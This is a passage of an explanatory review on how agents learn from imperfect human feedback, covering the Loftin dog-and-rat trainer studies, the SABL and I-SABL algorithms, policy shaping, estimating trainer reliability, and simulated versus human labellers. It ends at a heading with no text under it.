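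Comparing the two volunteer studies also supports the link. In the first half of their sessions, volunteers were reward-focused in 64 of 144 cases (44%) in the first study and 62 of 83 (75%) in the second, where dog trainers were much more common. The accounts differ on how the second group was recruited. Loftin, Peng and colleagues say they used the same sources in different proportions, while Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, say the whole group came from dog-training forums.

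These percentages are of sessions, and many people completed more than one. The 2014 report counts the 227 volunteer sessions as 227 participants, but the 2015 paper gives 105 as the number of people who completed a session, and its totals for the two studies add up to only 97. Loftin and colleagues report that 51 of the 71 people who completed a session in the first study trained at least two dogs, as did 18 of the 26 in the second. A few keen dog trainers with firm habits could therefore strongly affect the totals, and any significance test that treats sessions as separate people will overstate the evidence.

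### Other reasons for the gap

The gap between volunteers and crowd workers is too large to be due to chance, but the two groups also worked under different conditions. Crowd workers could double their pay by getting the dog to 90% accuracy, and the surest way to do that is to respond to everything the dog does. Loftin, Peng and colleagues acknowledge in *Learning Something from Nothing* that the bonus may have affected people's strategies. They did not run the task on Mechanical Turk without a bonus, so nobody knows how crowd workers would have behaved for a flat fee.

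The researchers also excluded crowd-worker sessions in which the dog learned the right action for fewer than half of the situations. The rule was meant to remove people who did the minimum to get paid, and it did not apply to volunteers. It could also have removed trainers who focused on reward, because some of the dogs ran a program that ignored silence. Such a dog learns little from a trainer who never comments on mistakes, so it is more likely to fall below the threshold.

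It is unclear how many people the rule removed, because the papers give different numbers of participants. *Learning Something from Nothing* reports 211 workers across the first three Mechanical Turk tasks. The 2015 paper lists 162, 162 and 120 for the same tasks, a total of 444, although the session counts are almost identical. The researchers do not explain the difference. If the larger numbers are right, many people dropped out or were excluded. For example, 162 workers trained a dog-like agent drawn as a snake in one task, but only 76 sessions appear in the results, so at least 86 of those workers have no session there.

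### Trainers rarely change strategy

A learning program that infers a trainer's strategy needs that strategy to stay the same for a while. Loftin and colleagues tested whether strategies did so by splitting each volunteer session at its midpoint and classifying the strategy in each half separately. The strategy was the same in both halves in 122 of 144 sessions in the first study (85%) and in 76 of 83 in the second (92%).

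The most common change, from reward-focused to balanced, happened in 10 sessions of the first study. The 2015 paper gives this as 6.9% of all 144 sessions. *Learning Something from Nothing* gives 15.6%, which matches 10 of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused.

Some trainers explained why they had changed their feedback. One ignored mistakes at first because the dog was "new" to the task, then started punishing them when it had "learned" what to do. Another always ignored mistakes but began to reward correct moves only at random as the dog improved. Her silence therefore meant that the dog was wrong at the start of the session, but meant very little near the end. The classification would miss this change if she still rewarded more than half of the correct moves.

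### Do the error rates show that crowd workers are more accurate?

Loftin and colleagues estimated that the volunteers in both studies gave the wrong response 8.5% of the time on average, compared with 3.4% for workers in the first Mechanical Turk task, who trained a dog or a robot. At face value, the volunteers made errors two and a half times as often as the crowd workers.

The researchers could only count a mistake if the trainer pressed a key. If she stayed silent because she thought a correct move was wrong, they missed the mistake. The estimate therefore depends on her strategy and on how well the dog is doing. For example, two trainers might each watch the dog make 100 moves and misjudge exactly 4% of them. The balanced trainer responds to every move, while the reward-focused trainer rewards every move she thinks is correct and never punishes.

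| Trainer | Wrong responses if the dog is right 25 times | Wrong responses if the dog is right 75 times |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 of 100 (4%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Reward-focused | 3 of 27 (11%) | 1 of 73 (1%) |

With the weaker dog, the reward-focused trainer misjudges 3 of the 75 wrong moves and rewards them. She also misjudges 1 of the 25 right moves, but this mistake doesn't show in her feedback because she gives no reward. She gives 24 deserved rewards and 3 undeserved ones, so her error rate looks like 11%, almost three times the true rate of 4%. With the better dog, her error rate looks far lower than it is.

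The volunteers used the reward-focused strategy much more often than the crowd workers, and many of them probably had dogs that learned more slowly. The crowd workers' dogs all ran SABL or I-SABL, two programs that Loftin and colleagues designed with trainers' strategies in mind. In the first volunteer study, dogs ran either SABL or one of two simpler programs that treat feedback as a number to maximise. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the simpler programs. A volunteer with a slower dog would have watched more wrong moves, and a reward-focused trainer's error rate looks worst when the dog is making wrong moves.

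Excluding poor crowd-worker sessions could matter even more. Loftin and colleagues mention the 50% rule when they describe how they counted strategies, but do not state whether they also applied it to the error rate. If they did, it would have removed many of the people who pressed keys without looking. Such people are wrong about half the time, so even a few of them can change an average. If one session in nine had come from such a person and the rest had an error rate of 3.4%, the overall error rate would be about 8.5%, the same as for the volunteers.

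The crowd workers may also have been more careful because they had money at stake. That would be evidence that bonuses help, but it would not mean that crowd workers are better judges than students or dog trainers. The published figures can't settle this because they have no margins of error or test of the difference. The volunteers' figure also combines students and dog trainers, so it can't show which of the two made more mistakes.

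Some of the errors had little to do with judgment. One participant kept pressing the wrong buttons at first, and another had trouble with the timing. A new rat arrived every two seconds, so a late response could count towards the next move. It is easy to see whether a dog is running towards a rat, so error rates of 3% or 8% may mostly reflect button and timing mistakes. They are little guide to how accurate the same people would be if the right action were hard to recognise.

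### Changing the animal, the sound and the pay

People might avoid punishing something that looks like a pet. To test this, Loftin and colleagues replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow in some of the Mechanical Turk tasks. The share of reward-focused sessions was 14% for the dog, 10% for the robot, 9% for the snake and 12% for the arrow. The differences between dog and robot and between snake and arrow were not statistically significant. Among workers who had never trained a dog, reward-focused sessions seemed to be more common with the dog than with the robot. The researchers, who describe this evidence as weak, suggest that empathy made these workers reluctant to punish the dog.

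In other tasks, the dog cried out when the worker punished it, or the screen showed what percentage of the task it had learned. The researchers tried each of these changes with each bonus size, recruiting 30 workers for every new version. The table shows the share of reward-focused sessions.

| Version of the task | Bonus of $0.25 | Bonus of $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog alone | 14% of 178 | 10% of 52 |
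| Accuracy on screen | 8% of 38 | 15% of 48 |
| Dog cries when punished | 24% of 25 | 24% of 46 |

None of the tests on these versions found a significant difference. At the lower bonus, comparing the accuracy display with the cry gave a p-value of 0.25, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. At the higher bonus, comparing all three versions gave a p-value of 0.35. Loftin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both the display and the cry made workers more likely to use a reward-focused strategy.

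Their numbers contradict this for the display, since the reward-focused share fell at one bonus level and rose at the other. The evidence for the cry is stronger. With both bonus levels combined, 24% of sessions with the cry were reward-focused, compared with 13% of sessions with a silent dog and no display. But several sessions could come from the same worker, and the researchers could not check whether anyone had their speakers on.

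When workers trained the ordinary dog, 85% of their sessions were balanced with a $0.25 bonus and 88% with a $0.75 bonus. The size of the bonus therefore doesn't seem to matter much, although offering one at all might.

### Who counts as a dog trainer?

The dog trainers in these studies were not necessarily professionals. The 2014 report calls them "amateur dog trainers", and the researchers relied on people's own ratings of their experience. One of the two communities was devoted to positive reinforcement, so its members had presumably joined because they already believed in rewarding dogs. The finding that they reward a cartoon dog and rarely punish it shows that people carry their habits over to a machine, but not that skilled dog trainers in general prefer this strategy.

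Professional dog trainers disagree about punishment. DeLeeuw and Williams (2026), in *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods*, interviewed 35 American dog trainers from the directories of three organisations that offer certification. Seventeen used reward-based methods and 18 used mixed methods, which add unpleasant measures such as a jerk on the leash or pressure from a prong collar. Mixed-methods trainers often call themselves "balanced", but the punishments they use are harsher than a key press after a wrong move.

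Reward-based and mixed-methods trainers both used rewards more than anything else. The mixed-methods trainers rated punishment as effective as reward, while the reward-based trainers rated it significantly less effective than the mixed-methods trainers did. Many of those who used punishment kept it for situations such as aggression or danger to the dog or its handler. Almost all of them said they would never punish a dog that was already distressed. A cartoon dog that misses a rat is neither dangerous nor distressed, so it is hard to guess from these interviews how a mixed-methods trainer would treat it.

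DeLeeuw and Williams only accepted people who had used unpleasant methods at some point, so the almost even split doesn't show how common each approach is. Of the 17 reward-based trainers, 14 had once used these methods deliberately and given them up, and the other three had used them only by accident. An earlier study by Johnson and Wynne, which DeLeeuw and Williams cite, gives a better idea of the profession. It found that 55 of 100 highly rated dog trainers used unpleasant methods, according to their online profiles, and that two-thirds listed no educational qualification. Dog training is largely unregulated in the United States, so anyone can call themselves a dog trainer.

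The interviews also rely on trainers' own accounts of their methods, which may differ from what they do in practice. The Pet Professional Guild, which opposes the use of force in training, lists itself as the study's funder on its *PPG Scholarly Circle* page. This is a reason for some caution about how the results are framed, although the mixed-methods trainers were able to explain their views at length.

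Dog owners also mix reward and punishment. *Dog Owners' Use of Training Methods* (Weber, Lund and colleagues, 2026) examined how owners' ethical views relate to the methods they choose. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Ethical Beliefs Shape How People Train Their Dogs*, 97% of the 500 American owners surveyed used praise at least some of the time, 86% used treats or toys, 42% used verbal reprimands and 25% used physical corrections. Only 18% combined frequent rewards with very little punishment. The sample may not represent the average owner, because it came mainly from Facebook groups and 61% of respondents worked with dogs professionally. Still, the survey suggests that a consistently reward-focused strategy is unusual even among people who know dogs well.

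### How owners reward real dogs

Filming can show whether people reward the right behaviour at the right moment, which surveys and interviews cannot. Browne (2015), in *The Effects of Delayed Positive Reinforcement on Learning in Dogs*, filmed 15 owners at beginners' classes in New Zealand and timed their responses when their dogs sat or lay down on command. Praise usually came first, with an average delay of 0.62 seconds, compared with 0.98 seconds for food. Individual owners' average delay before praise ranged from 0.28 to 1.67 seconds.

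A delay of this length can make the owner reward the wrong behavior. One owner kept telling a dog to sit and then rewarding it for lying down, because the dog had changed position before the reward arrived.

The owners also left many correct responses unrewarded. The dogs obeyed 958 of the 1,810 commands that Browne could analyse, but their owners did not reward 553 (58%) of those responses. One owner rewarded 90% of correct responses and another only 22%. Ten of the 15 owners would not count as reward-focused or balanced under the rule that Loftin and colleagues used, because they did not reward more than half of the correct responses. These owners were beginners, and professionals may well be quicker and more consistent. But people at home may do worse, since these owners had chosen to take a class, had an instructor nearby and knew they were on camera.

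To find out whether such delays matter, Browne trained 60 dogs to put their heads over one of two boxes, with a machine controlling when the food arrived. When the food came immediately, 60% of the dogs learned the task. When it came a second late, only 25% did. When the dogs heard an immediate beep and got food a second later, which is roughly how a clicker works, 40% learned it. Each group had 20 dogs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that a second's delay makes it much harder for a dog to learn something new.

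Yet dogs do learn from owners who are this slow. Browne filmed another group of owners and found a possible reason. In 75% of cases, the owner made some movement, such as reaching out a hand, before giving any deliberate feedback. These movements came on average 0.31 seconds after the dog's response, so the dog may have known that a reward was coming well before it heard any praise.

A cartoon dog gets no such help, because the program receives only key presses. Much of what a good dog trainer knows, such as how to read a dog's posture or hold its attention, is also useless in a task with two keys and a drawing. The studies by Loftin and colleagues therefore tested whether dog trainers bring their habits to a machine, but gave them little chance to show their skill.

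No later study seems to have asked students, dog trainers and crowd workers to train the same agent. MacGlashan co-authored the dog-and-rat studies, but MacGlashan and colleagues recruited only crowd workers when they used virtual dogs to show that feedback is policy-dependent. A fairer comparison would give every group the same learning program and the same pay, and count each person once. Researchers would also need to pause occasionally to ask trainers what they thought of a move they had not responded to, since that is the only way to find mistakes hidden by a lack of feedback.

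## How can an agent learn from trainers who differ and make mistakes?

An agent can learn from an imperfect trainer if it treats each response as evidence about which action is correct. It has to allow for how often the trainer makes mistakes and for what the trainer's silence means. With human trainers, agents that do this have learned faster than agents that treat feedback as a number, but the main experiments used one very easy task. Most other tests used simulated trainers, whose mistakes are simpler than people's.

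### A model of the trainer

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer by her error rate, ε, and her probabilities of staying silent after an action she thinks is correct, μ₊, or incorrect, μ₋. In their model, she first judges the action, perhaps wrongly, and then decides whether to respond. If she responds, she rewards an action she thinks is correct and punishes one she thinks is incorrect.

| Response | Probability after a correct action | Probability after an incorrect action |
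|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

The formulas for silence have two parts because the trainer may stay silent after judging the action rightly or after misjudging it.

Suppose a reward-focused trainer has an error rate of 0.05, a μ₊ of 0.1 and a μ₋ of 0.9. After a correct action, she rewards the agent 85.5% of the time, punishes it 0.5% of the time and gives no response 14% of the time. After an incorrect action, she rewards it 4.5% of the time, punishes it 9.5% of the time and gives no response 86% of the time.

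Suppose she is training the cartoon dog to chase rats. A rat appears at a point the dog has not seen before, so each of the four directions has a 25% chance of being correct. The dog runs left and the trainer does nothing. The program updates each probability by multiplying it by the chance that she would stay silent if that direction were correct. For left this gives 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.035, and for each of the others 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.215. Dividing by the total of 0.68 gives about 5% for left and 32% for each of the others. A punishment would have reduced left to 2%, so this trainer's silence is almost as strong evidence against left as a punishment would be.

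The program learns nothing from the silence of a balanced trainer whose μ values are both 0.1, because she is silent 10% of the time whether the dog is right or wrong. If the trainer is punishment-focused, with the reward-focused trainer's two μ values swapped, silence raises the probability of left from 25% to 67%. A program that mistakes a reward-focused trainer for a punishment-focused one will therefore keep making wrong moves because she doesn't punish them.

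Rewards and punishments don't have this problem. The trainer's strategy affects how often she gives a reward, but by the same factor for correct and incorrect actions, so it cancels out of the calculation. With an error rate of 0.05, one reward raises the probability that a direction is correct from 25% to 86%, whatever her strategy.

### SABL: learning when the strategy is known

Loftin and colleagues built this calculation into a program called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning). For the rat task, SABL keeps a table with a row for each of the 12 points where a rat can appear and a column for each direction. Every entry starts at 25%. When a rat appears, the dog runs in the direction with the highest probability in that row. The program then waits for a response and updates the row as above. If the trainer presses several keys after one move, only the last one counts, so she can correct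 a mistake immediately.

The reward-focused trainer from the example can teach a direction with a single reward. After her first silence, the probability of left is 5%, so when a rat next appears at the same point, the dog tries something else, such as right. If she is silent again, left and right are at 7% each, and up and down are at 43% each. The dog then tries up, she rewards it, and the probability of up rises to 93%.

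SABL must be given the trainer's error rate and strategy before training starts, but designers rarely know them. To be safe, they can set μ₊ and μ₋ equal so that the program ignores silence. This keeps it from misreading silence, but also from learning anything from it. In the example, all four directions would still be at 25% after two wrong moves.

### I-SABL: working out the strategy

A second program, I-SABL (Inferring SABL), estimates the trainer's strategy during training. It can do this because rewards and punishments mean the same thing under every strategy. Once this feedback has shown the correct direction for a few rats, the program can check how the trainer responds when the dog gets those rats right or wrong.

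Suppose the program has already determined that up is correct for one rat, and assigns equal probability to all three strategies. The dog runs left by mistake and the trainer is silent. A reward-focused trainer would be silent 86% of the time, a balanced one 10% and a punishment-focused one 14%. The probability that she is reward-focused therefore rises from 33% to 78%. A second silence after a known mistake would raise it to 96%. The program can then treat her silence as a sign of error for the other rats too.

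In practice, the program is uncertain about the correct directions and the strategy at the same time, so it alternates between them. It starts with a random guess at the correct direction for every rat and calculates how well each combination of μ₊ and μ₋ would explain the trainer's responses if that guess were right. It then gives each direction a score:

score = α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

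The weight α is ln((1 − ε)/ε), the natural logarithm of the odds that the trainer judges an action correctly. To find the weight β, the program divides the chance of silence after a correct action by the chance of silence after an incorrect one and takes the logarithm. It averages this logarithm over the possible strategies, weighting each by how well it fits. The highest-scoring directions become the new guess, and the program repeats these steps until the guess stops changing.

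For the reward-focused trainer in the example, α is 2.9 and β would settle near −1.8, so a silence counts about 60% as much as a punishment. For the punishment-focused trainer, β would be near +1.8. For the balanced trainer, β would be about 0, so silence would not affect the score.

### What happened with real trainers

In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two simpler programs. SABL also needed significantly fewer moves to get three-quarters of the directions right. Both simpler programs scored a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, then chose the direction with the highest average score. The one that reached 17% ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as 0.

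Loftin and colleagues had set SABL to expect a balanced trainer and so to ignore silence, which means these results do not show that it benefited from interpreting silence. SABL may have been helped by its rule of counting only the last key press after a move, where the other programs added up every press. If a trainer mistakenly pressed the reward key three times after one wrong move, a program that added up her presses would need four single punishments to score that direction below an untried one, while SABL would need two. The researchers did not test this rule separately, so it is unclear how much of SABL's advantage came from the rule and how much from treating feedback as evidence.

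The second study gives better evidence about silence because it compared SABL with I-SABL, which both count only the last key press. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The programs differed little in how quickly they got half or three-quarters of the directions right. They diverged later, which makes sense because I-SABL needs some rewards and punishments before it can infer what silence means.

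Loftin and colleagues think SABL did so much worse than in the first study because more of the volunteers were dog trainers, who often ignore mistakes. I-SABL may therefore help less with crowd workers, most of whom give balanced feedback. The second study left out the two programs that treat feedback as a number, so nobody has compared them directly with I-SABL. The significance tests treated each session as if it came from a different person, so the reported p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

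### Guessing the strategy wrong

To find out how much a wrong assumption slows learning, the researchers used simulated trainers on a 15-by-15 grid. The agent had to work out which of 48 squares was the goal and which of two kinds of obstacle, if any, to avoid, making 192 possible tasks. Each response gave it information about many tasks at once. For example, a punishment for moving up from one square counted against every task whose best route goes up from there. The table shows the average number of steps before the agent identified the right task.

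| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL expecting balanced | SABL expecting reward-focused | SABL expecting punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

These averages have margins of error of 9 to 28 steps. Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time with a reward-focused or punishment-focused trainer, and assuming the opposite strategy usually prevented learning altogether. I-SABL took about as long as a SABL program that knew the right strategy, except perhaps with the punishment-focused trainer, where the margins are too wide to tell.

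I-SABL needed the fewest responses from the punishment-focused trainer, 15 compared with 54 from the reward-focused trainer, because as the agent improved, the trainer could confirm its choices by doing nothing. Real people almost never train this way, even though it would save them effort.

Loftin and colleagues generated the simulated trainers' responses with the same model that SABL and I-SABL use to interpret them, and with the same error rate. The results therefore show how the programs perform if the model is correct. Real trainers differ from it in at least two ways. Some change strategy during a session, which the programs don't allow for. People may also reward an imperfect action because it is an improvement, as the crowd workers did when MacGlashan and colleagues showed them a dog taking a detour. The model doesn't include partly correct actions, so SABL would count such a reward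 as evidence that the detour is the correct route.

### Policy shaping

SABL learns only from the trainer, but many agents also have a programmed reward. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed a way to combine the two. Its program, Advise, describes the trainer with a single number, C, the probability that any signal she gives is right, which is 1 − ε in the terms used so far. C is 0.5 for a trainer who responds at random and 1 for a trainer who is always right (*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, 2021).

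Suppose the trainer has given an action p positive signals and n negative ones. If the action is right, the probability of those signals is proportional to C to the power p, times (1 − C) to the power n. If it is wrong, C and 1 − C change places. When right and wrong are equally likely to begin with, most of the terms cancel, and the probability that the action is right becomes

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

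where Δ is p − n, the surplus of positive over negative signals. Each extra positive signal multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C). The volunteers who trained the cartoon dog had an estimated error rate of 8.5%, which corresponds to a C of 0.915, so one positive signal from them makes the action 91.5% likely to be right. A trainer with a C of 0.6 would need to give about six positive signals to provide the same evidence.

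The program then multiplies these probabilities by the ones the agent has learned from the programmed reward. Suppose the corridor robot's experience favours left by 70% to 30%, and the trainer rewards it once for rolling right. If her C is 0.915, the probability of rolling right rises to 82%. If her C is 0.6, it rises only to 39%, so the robot still favours left. The robot's experience can therefore protect it from an unreliable trainer. The robot also cannot get stuck looping to collect praise, because the trainer's feedback is not part of the total it maximises.

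Griffith and colleagues report that Advise worked well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* notes that Advise outperformed other methods when the feedback was artificial, and that later researchers validated it with human trainers. Unlike I-SABL, Advise learns nothing about the correct action when the trainer gives no feedback.

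### When the trainer is less reliable than expected

The policy shaping formula gives the same result for ten positive and seven negative signals as for three positive signals, because Δ, the difference between the two counts, is 3 in both cases. With a C of 0.915, it gives a 99.9% probability that the action is right. But a trainer who gave ten positive and seven negative signals for the same action was right at most 10 times out of 17, so her C for that action is probably closer to 0.6, which lowers the probability to 77%.

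Overestimating C makes the program too confident, but the trainer's feedback still steers the agent towards the right actions on average as long as she is right more than half of the time. If she is usually wrong, perhaps because she has confused the two keys, her feedback steers it towards the wrong ones. This may explain why people disagree about how much an accurate estimate of C matters. A reviewer of the original paper, in comments published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, judged the method not very sensitive to C. But Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, found that a wrong value could do severe harm. They fixed C at 0.8 and tested simulated trainers of varying accuracy, including some who were usually wrong.

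They also showed how a program can estimate C while it learns. It starts with a C of 0.5, which gives the trainer's feedback no weight, and uses the agent's own experience to judge whether an action is right. Suppose that experience makes an action 90% likely to be right, and the trainer has rewarded it four times and punished it once. The expected share of right signals is

(0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) / 5 = 0.74

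The program then uses 0.74 as its estimate of C to recalculate how likely the action is to be right. The probability is now more than 99%, which raises the estimate of C to about 0.80. The program repeats these steps until the estimate settles, then averages its estimates across the situations the agent meets, giving more weight to those with more feedback.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this in a small version of Pac-Man, with simulated trainers who commented on 20% of moves. Once the program had estimated C, a trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the program could reverse the first trainer's feedback. Trainers who were right close to 50% of the time helped least.

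This method relies on the programmed reward as an independent check. Without that reward, a program with two possible actions cannot distinguish a trainer who wants the robot to go right from one who wants it to go left but has swapped the keys. SABL has no independent check and does not estimate ε, so its designers must choose its value.

### Several trainers of unequal quality

Estimating C for each person also lets a program learn from several trainers at once. Yamagata and colleagues multiply the odds from each trainer, so more reliable trainers have more influence. Suppose a trainer with a C of 0.9 approves of an action and two trainers with a C of 0.6 disapprove. If the odds start even, the approval multiplies them by 9 and each disapproval divides them by 1.5. The action then has an 80% chance of being right (odds of 4 to 1), although a majority vote would have rejected it.

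The experiment used eight simulated trainers whose C values (the probability that a trainer's signal is right) were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, so on average signals were right only 55% of the time. The program's estimates of C approached the true values for all eight trainers. The program earned more points than an agent that learned from the game alone, and more than one that assumed every trainer had a C of 0.8.

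Real groups are unlikely to contain many people who are wrong 80% of the time on an easy task. A more realistic problem is a trainer who is reliable in most situations and unreliable in a few. A single C per trainer does not capture this variation, and Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for different groups of situations, though each estimate would then rest on less feedback.

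An agent can also choose one teacher at a time, but its choice can depend on something other than the teacher's accuracy. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) simulated an agent learning to cross a grid with five teachers, which were programs that recommended actions rather than giving reward or punishment. Each teacher had learned the same task with a different scoring system, and the agent consulted the one with the highest cumulative reward. 93% of the time, it chose the teacher whose scoring system gave the smallest reward for reaching the goal.

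Mesto and Cruz attribute this to the penalties for each step, which dominate the scores while the agent is still failing. Their explanation is incomplete, because another teacher's scoring system had a smaller step penalty and a larger reward for the goal. The result still suggests that total reward is a poor way to choose between human trainers, since a generous trainer and a strict one could be equally accurate.

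In a separate experiment, Mesto and Cruz moved the goal every ten attempts and varied how often the teachers were available and how often they were right. Learning broke down when either availability or accuracy fell below about 60%. This threshold probably doesn't apply to human teachers, because the simulated teachers, when wrong, always recommended the worst possible action.

### Mistakes that repeat

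All these calculations treat each signal as independent evidence. For example, a trainer with a C of 0.9 might punish the robot five times for backing away from an obstacle. If her errors were independent, the probability that backing away was right would be about 1 in 59,000. But if she believes that robots should never reverse, she will punish the move every time. All five punishments reflect that one belief, so the probability that the move is right should stay at about 10%, where it was after the first punishment.

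More feedback from a biased trainer therefore increases the program's confidence in her mistaken belief. Feedback from other trainers who share that belief has the same effect, because the program treats eight people who each punish the move once as eight independent sources of evidence.

Timing can cause repeated errors too. If a trainer is always slow and the dog applies each response to the move after the one she meant, she may repeatedly reward whatever it does after a correct move. SABL and I-SABL don't correct for such delays. A programmed reward can limit the damage from either kind of error, since the agent's own experience may eventually outweigh the trainer's mistake. But the more often she repeats the mistake, the more contrary experience the agent needs.

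### How researchers simulate mistakes

Researchers use simulated trainers because they are quick, cheap and have a known error rate. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a standard set of them for agents that learn from comparisons. The teacher sees two short clips of a simulated robot and chooses the better one, and the program fits a reward model to the choices, as in RLHF. A perfect simulated teacher always picks the clip that earns more under the task's own reward. The others each depart from this in one way:

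- One reverses its choice at random 10% of the time.
- One chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it is close to guessing when the clips are about equally good.
- One gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a moment ten steps before the end counts about 35% as much as the last one.
- One declares a tie when the clips are about equally good.
- One skips the question when neither clip shows anything useful.

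Lee and colleagues tested two of the then-leading learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well when the choices were correct, but often did badly with the teachers that reversed choices or followed the Bradley-Terry formula. An error rate of 10% is close to the 8.5% estimated for the dog-and-rat volunteers, so even ordinary carelessness could be a serious problem for these methods. On a harder task, making a four-legged robot walk, the teachers that declared ties or skipped questions were more useful than the perfect one.

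### Do simulated teachers match people?

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared a perfect simulated teacher with a human crowd. Agents learned to make a simulated two-legged figure stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority choice became the label. In all, 2,033 people took part. Each agent learned from 1,000 labelled pairs over ten rounds, then continued training without new labels.

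The table gives each agent's performance as a fraction of what an agent achieved with the task's own reward.

| Task | Crowd, during the rounds | Simulated, during the rounds | Crowd, afterwards | Simulated, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

During the ten rounds, the simulated teacher was a good substitute for the crowd. Afterwards, the agents trained on its labels did better on every task than those trained on the crowd's, especially standing. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people could no longer guide an agent once its behaviour was close to the target. For example, the figure that the crowd taught to walk was running, since both feet left the ground at once.

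The comparison favours the simulated teacher because the same reward function produced its labels and scored the agents. If people had a slightly different idea of what good standing looks like, agents trained on their labels would have lost points for following it. But the crowd labels were majority choices among 50 people, so an individual trainer would probably do worse.

The crowd's labels worked better in the first round, when both teachers labelled the same pairs of clips and the figure was moving almost at random. Agents trained on them scored 0.66 for standing, 0.87 for walking and 1.01 for running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for agents trained on the simulated labels. The two sets of labels matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Metcalf and colleagues think people had an advantage because they could call two bad clips a tie, while the simulated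 teacher always picked a winner. This fits B-Pref's finding that a teacher who declares ties can be more useful than a perfect one.

Agreement among the people was a poor guide to how useful their labels were. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Yet the crowd outperformed the simulated teacher in the first round and fell behind it after the last. When the researchers trained agents only on the first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the agents scored lower at standing and walking than agents trained on randomly chosen pairs. Training on the pairs with the lowest agreement led to even lower scores. People may agree most easily on obvious comparisons, from which an agent has less to learn.

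Few methods have been compared this way. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of research on learning from preferences between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than the authors. Authors know what feedback their algorithm needs, so a test that uses their own feedback is weak evidence of how it would work with anyone else.

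Kharyal and colleagues tested their own method with eight participants, who rated single clips of a simulated robot instead of comparing pairs. The participants chose how many grades to use, from 4 to 12, and often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar scores under the task's own reward. Even so, agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. With so few participants, this result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The participants also rated a fixed set of clips, so they never had to guide an agent already close to the target, which the crowd in the study by Metcalf and colleagues found hardest.

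## Are some individuals better trainers than others?

Some people probably train agents better than others. When 50 adults trained agents in the same three games, those who did well on tests of prediction and spatial reasoning tended to produce better agents. But the tests seem to account for only about a fifth of the variation between agents, and nobody measured whether the high scorers' feedback was more accurate. Pooling the feedback of all 50 removed most of the high scorers' advantage.

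### Fifty trainers and six tests

A team led from Duke University ran these experiments and described them in two papers. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) presents a platform for studying people who work with AI agents, and *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) presents a new learning program. Each paper reports on 50 adults who took the same six tests. Some or all of them may be the same people, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first.

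The trainers guided agents in three games. In bowling, the agent chose where to release the ball and how to steer it, and scored a point for each pin it knocked down. In Find Treasure, the agent had 15 seconds to reach a chest in a maze and could see only the parts it had explored. In hide-and-seek, it had 15 seconds to catch an opponent that ran away when the agent came near.

In the *CREW* experiment, trainers clicked "positive" or "negative", and the agent learned with a neural-network version of TAMER. In the *GUIDE* experiment, trainers gave a continuous score by holding the mouse over a scale. The program added this score to the game's reward at every step. It also learned to predict the score, so training could continue for 10 minutes after the trainer stopped.

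Before training, everyone took the tests in the table. The last column shows whether Zhang, Ji and Chen found a statistically significant link between each test and the agents' performance.

| Test | What the person did | Significant link in *CREW* |
|---|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Dragged a ball level with a target | None reported |
| Reflex | Clicked when the screen turned green | Hide-and-seek (unclear) |
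| Theory of behaviour | Watched a moving ball and predicted its position | Find Treasure |
| Mental rotation | Found the one piece of three that no rotation would match to a target | Find Treasure, total |
| Mental fitting | Found the one piece of three that fitted a target | Find Treasure, total |
| Spatial mapping | Watched an agent cross a maze, then picked out the maze from three | Dropped from the analysis |

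Both papers compare agents trained by the 15 people with the highest test scores to agents trained by all 50. In *CREW*, the top 15 trained better agents on average, most clearly in Find Treasure. In *GUIDE*, their agents came closer to the performance of an agent trained on expert-designed rewards. These comparisons understate the difference between the top 15 and the other 35, because the group of 50 includes the top 15. If the top 15's agents found the treasure 70% of the time and the others' agents found it 50% of the time, the average for all 50 would be 56%, and the comparison would show a gap of 14 points instead of 20.

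### How strong is the link?

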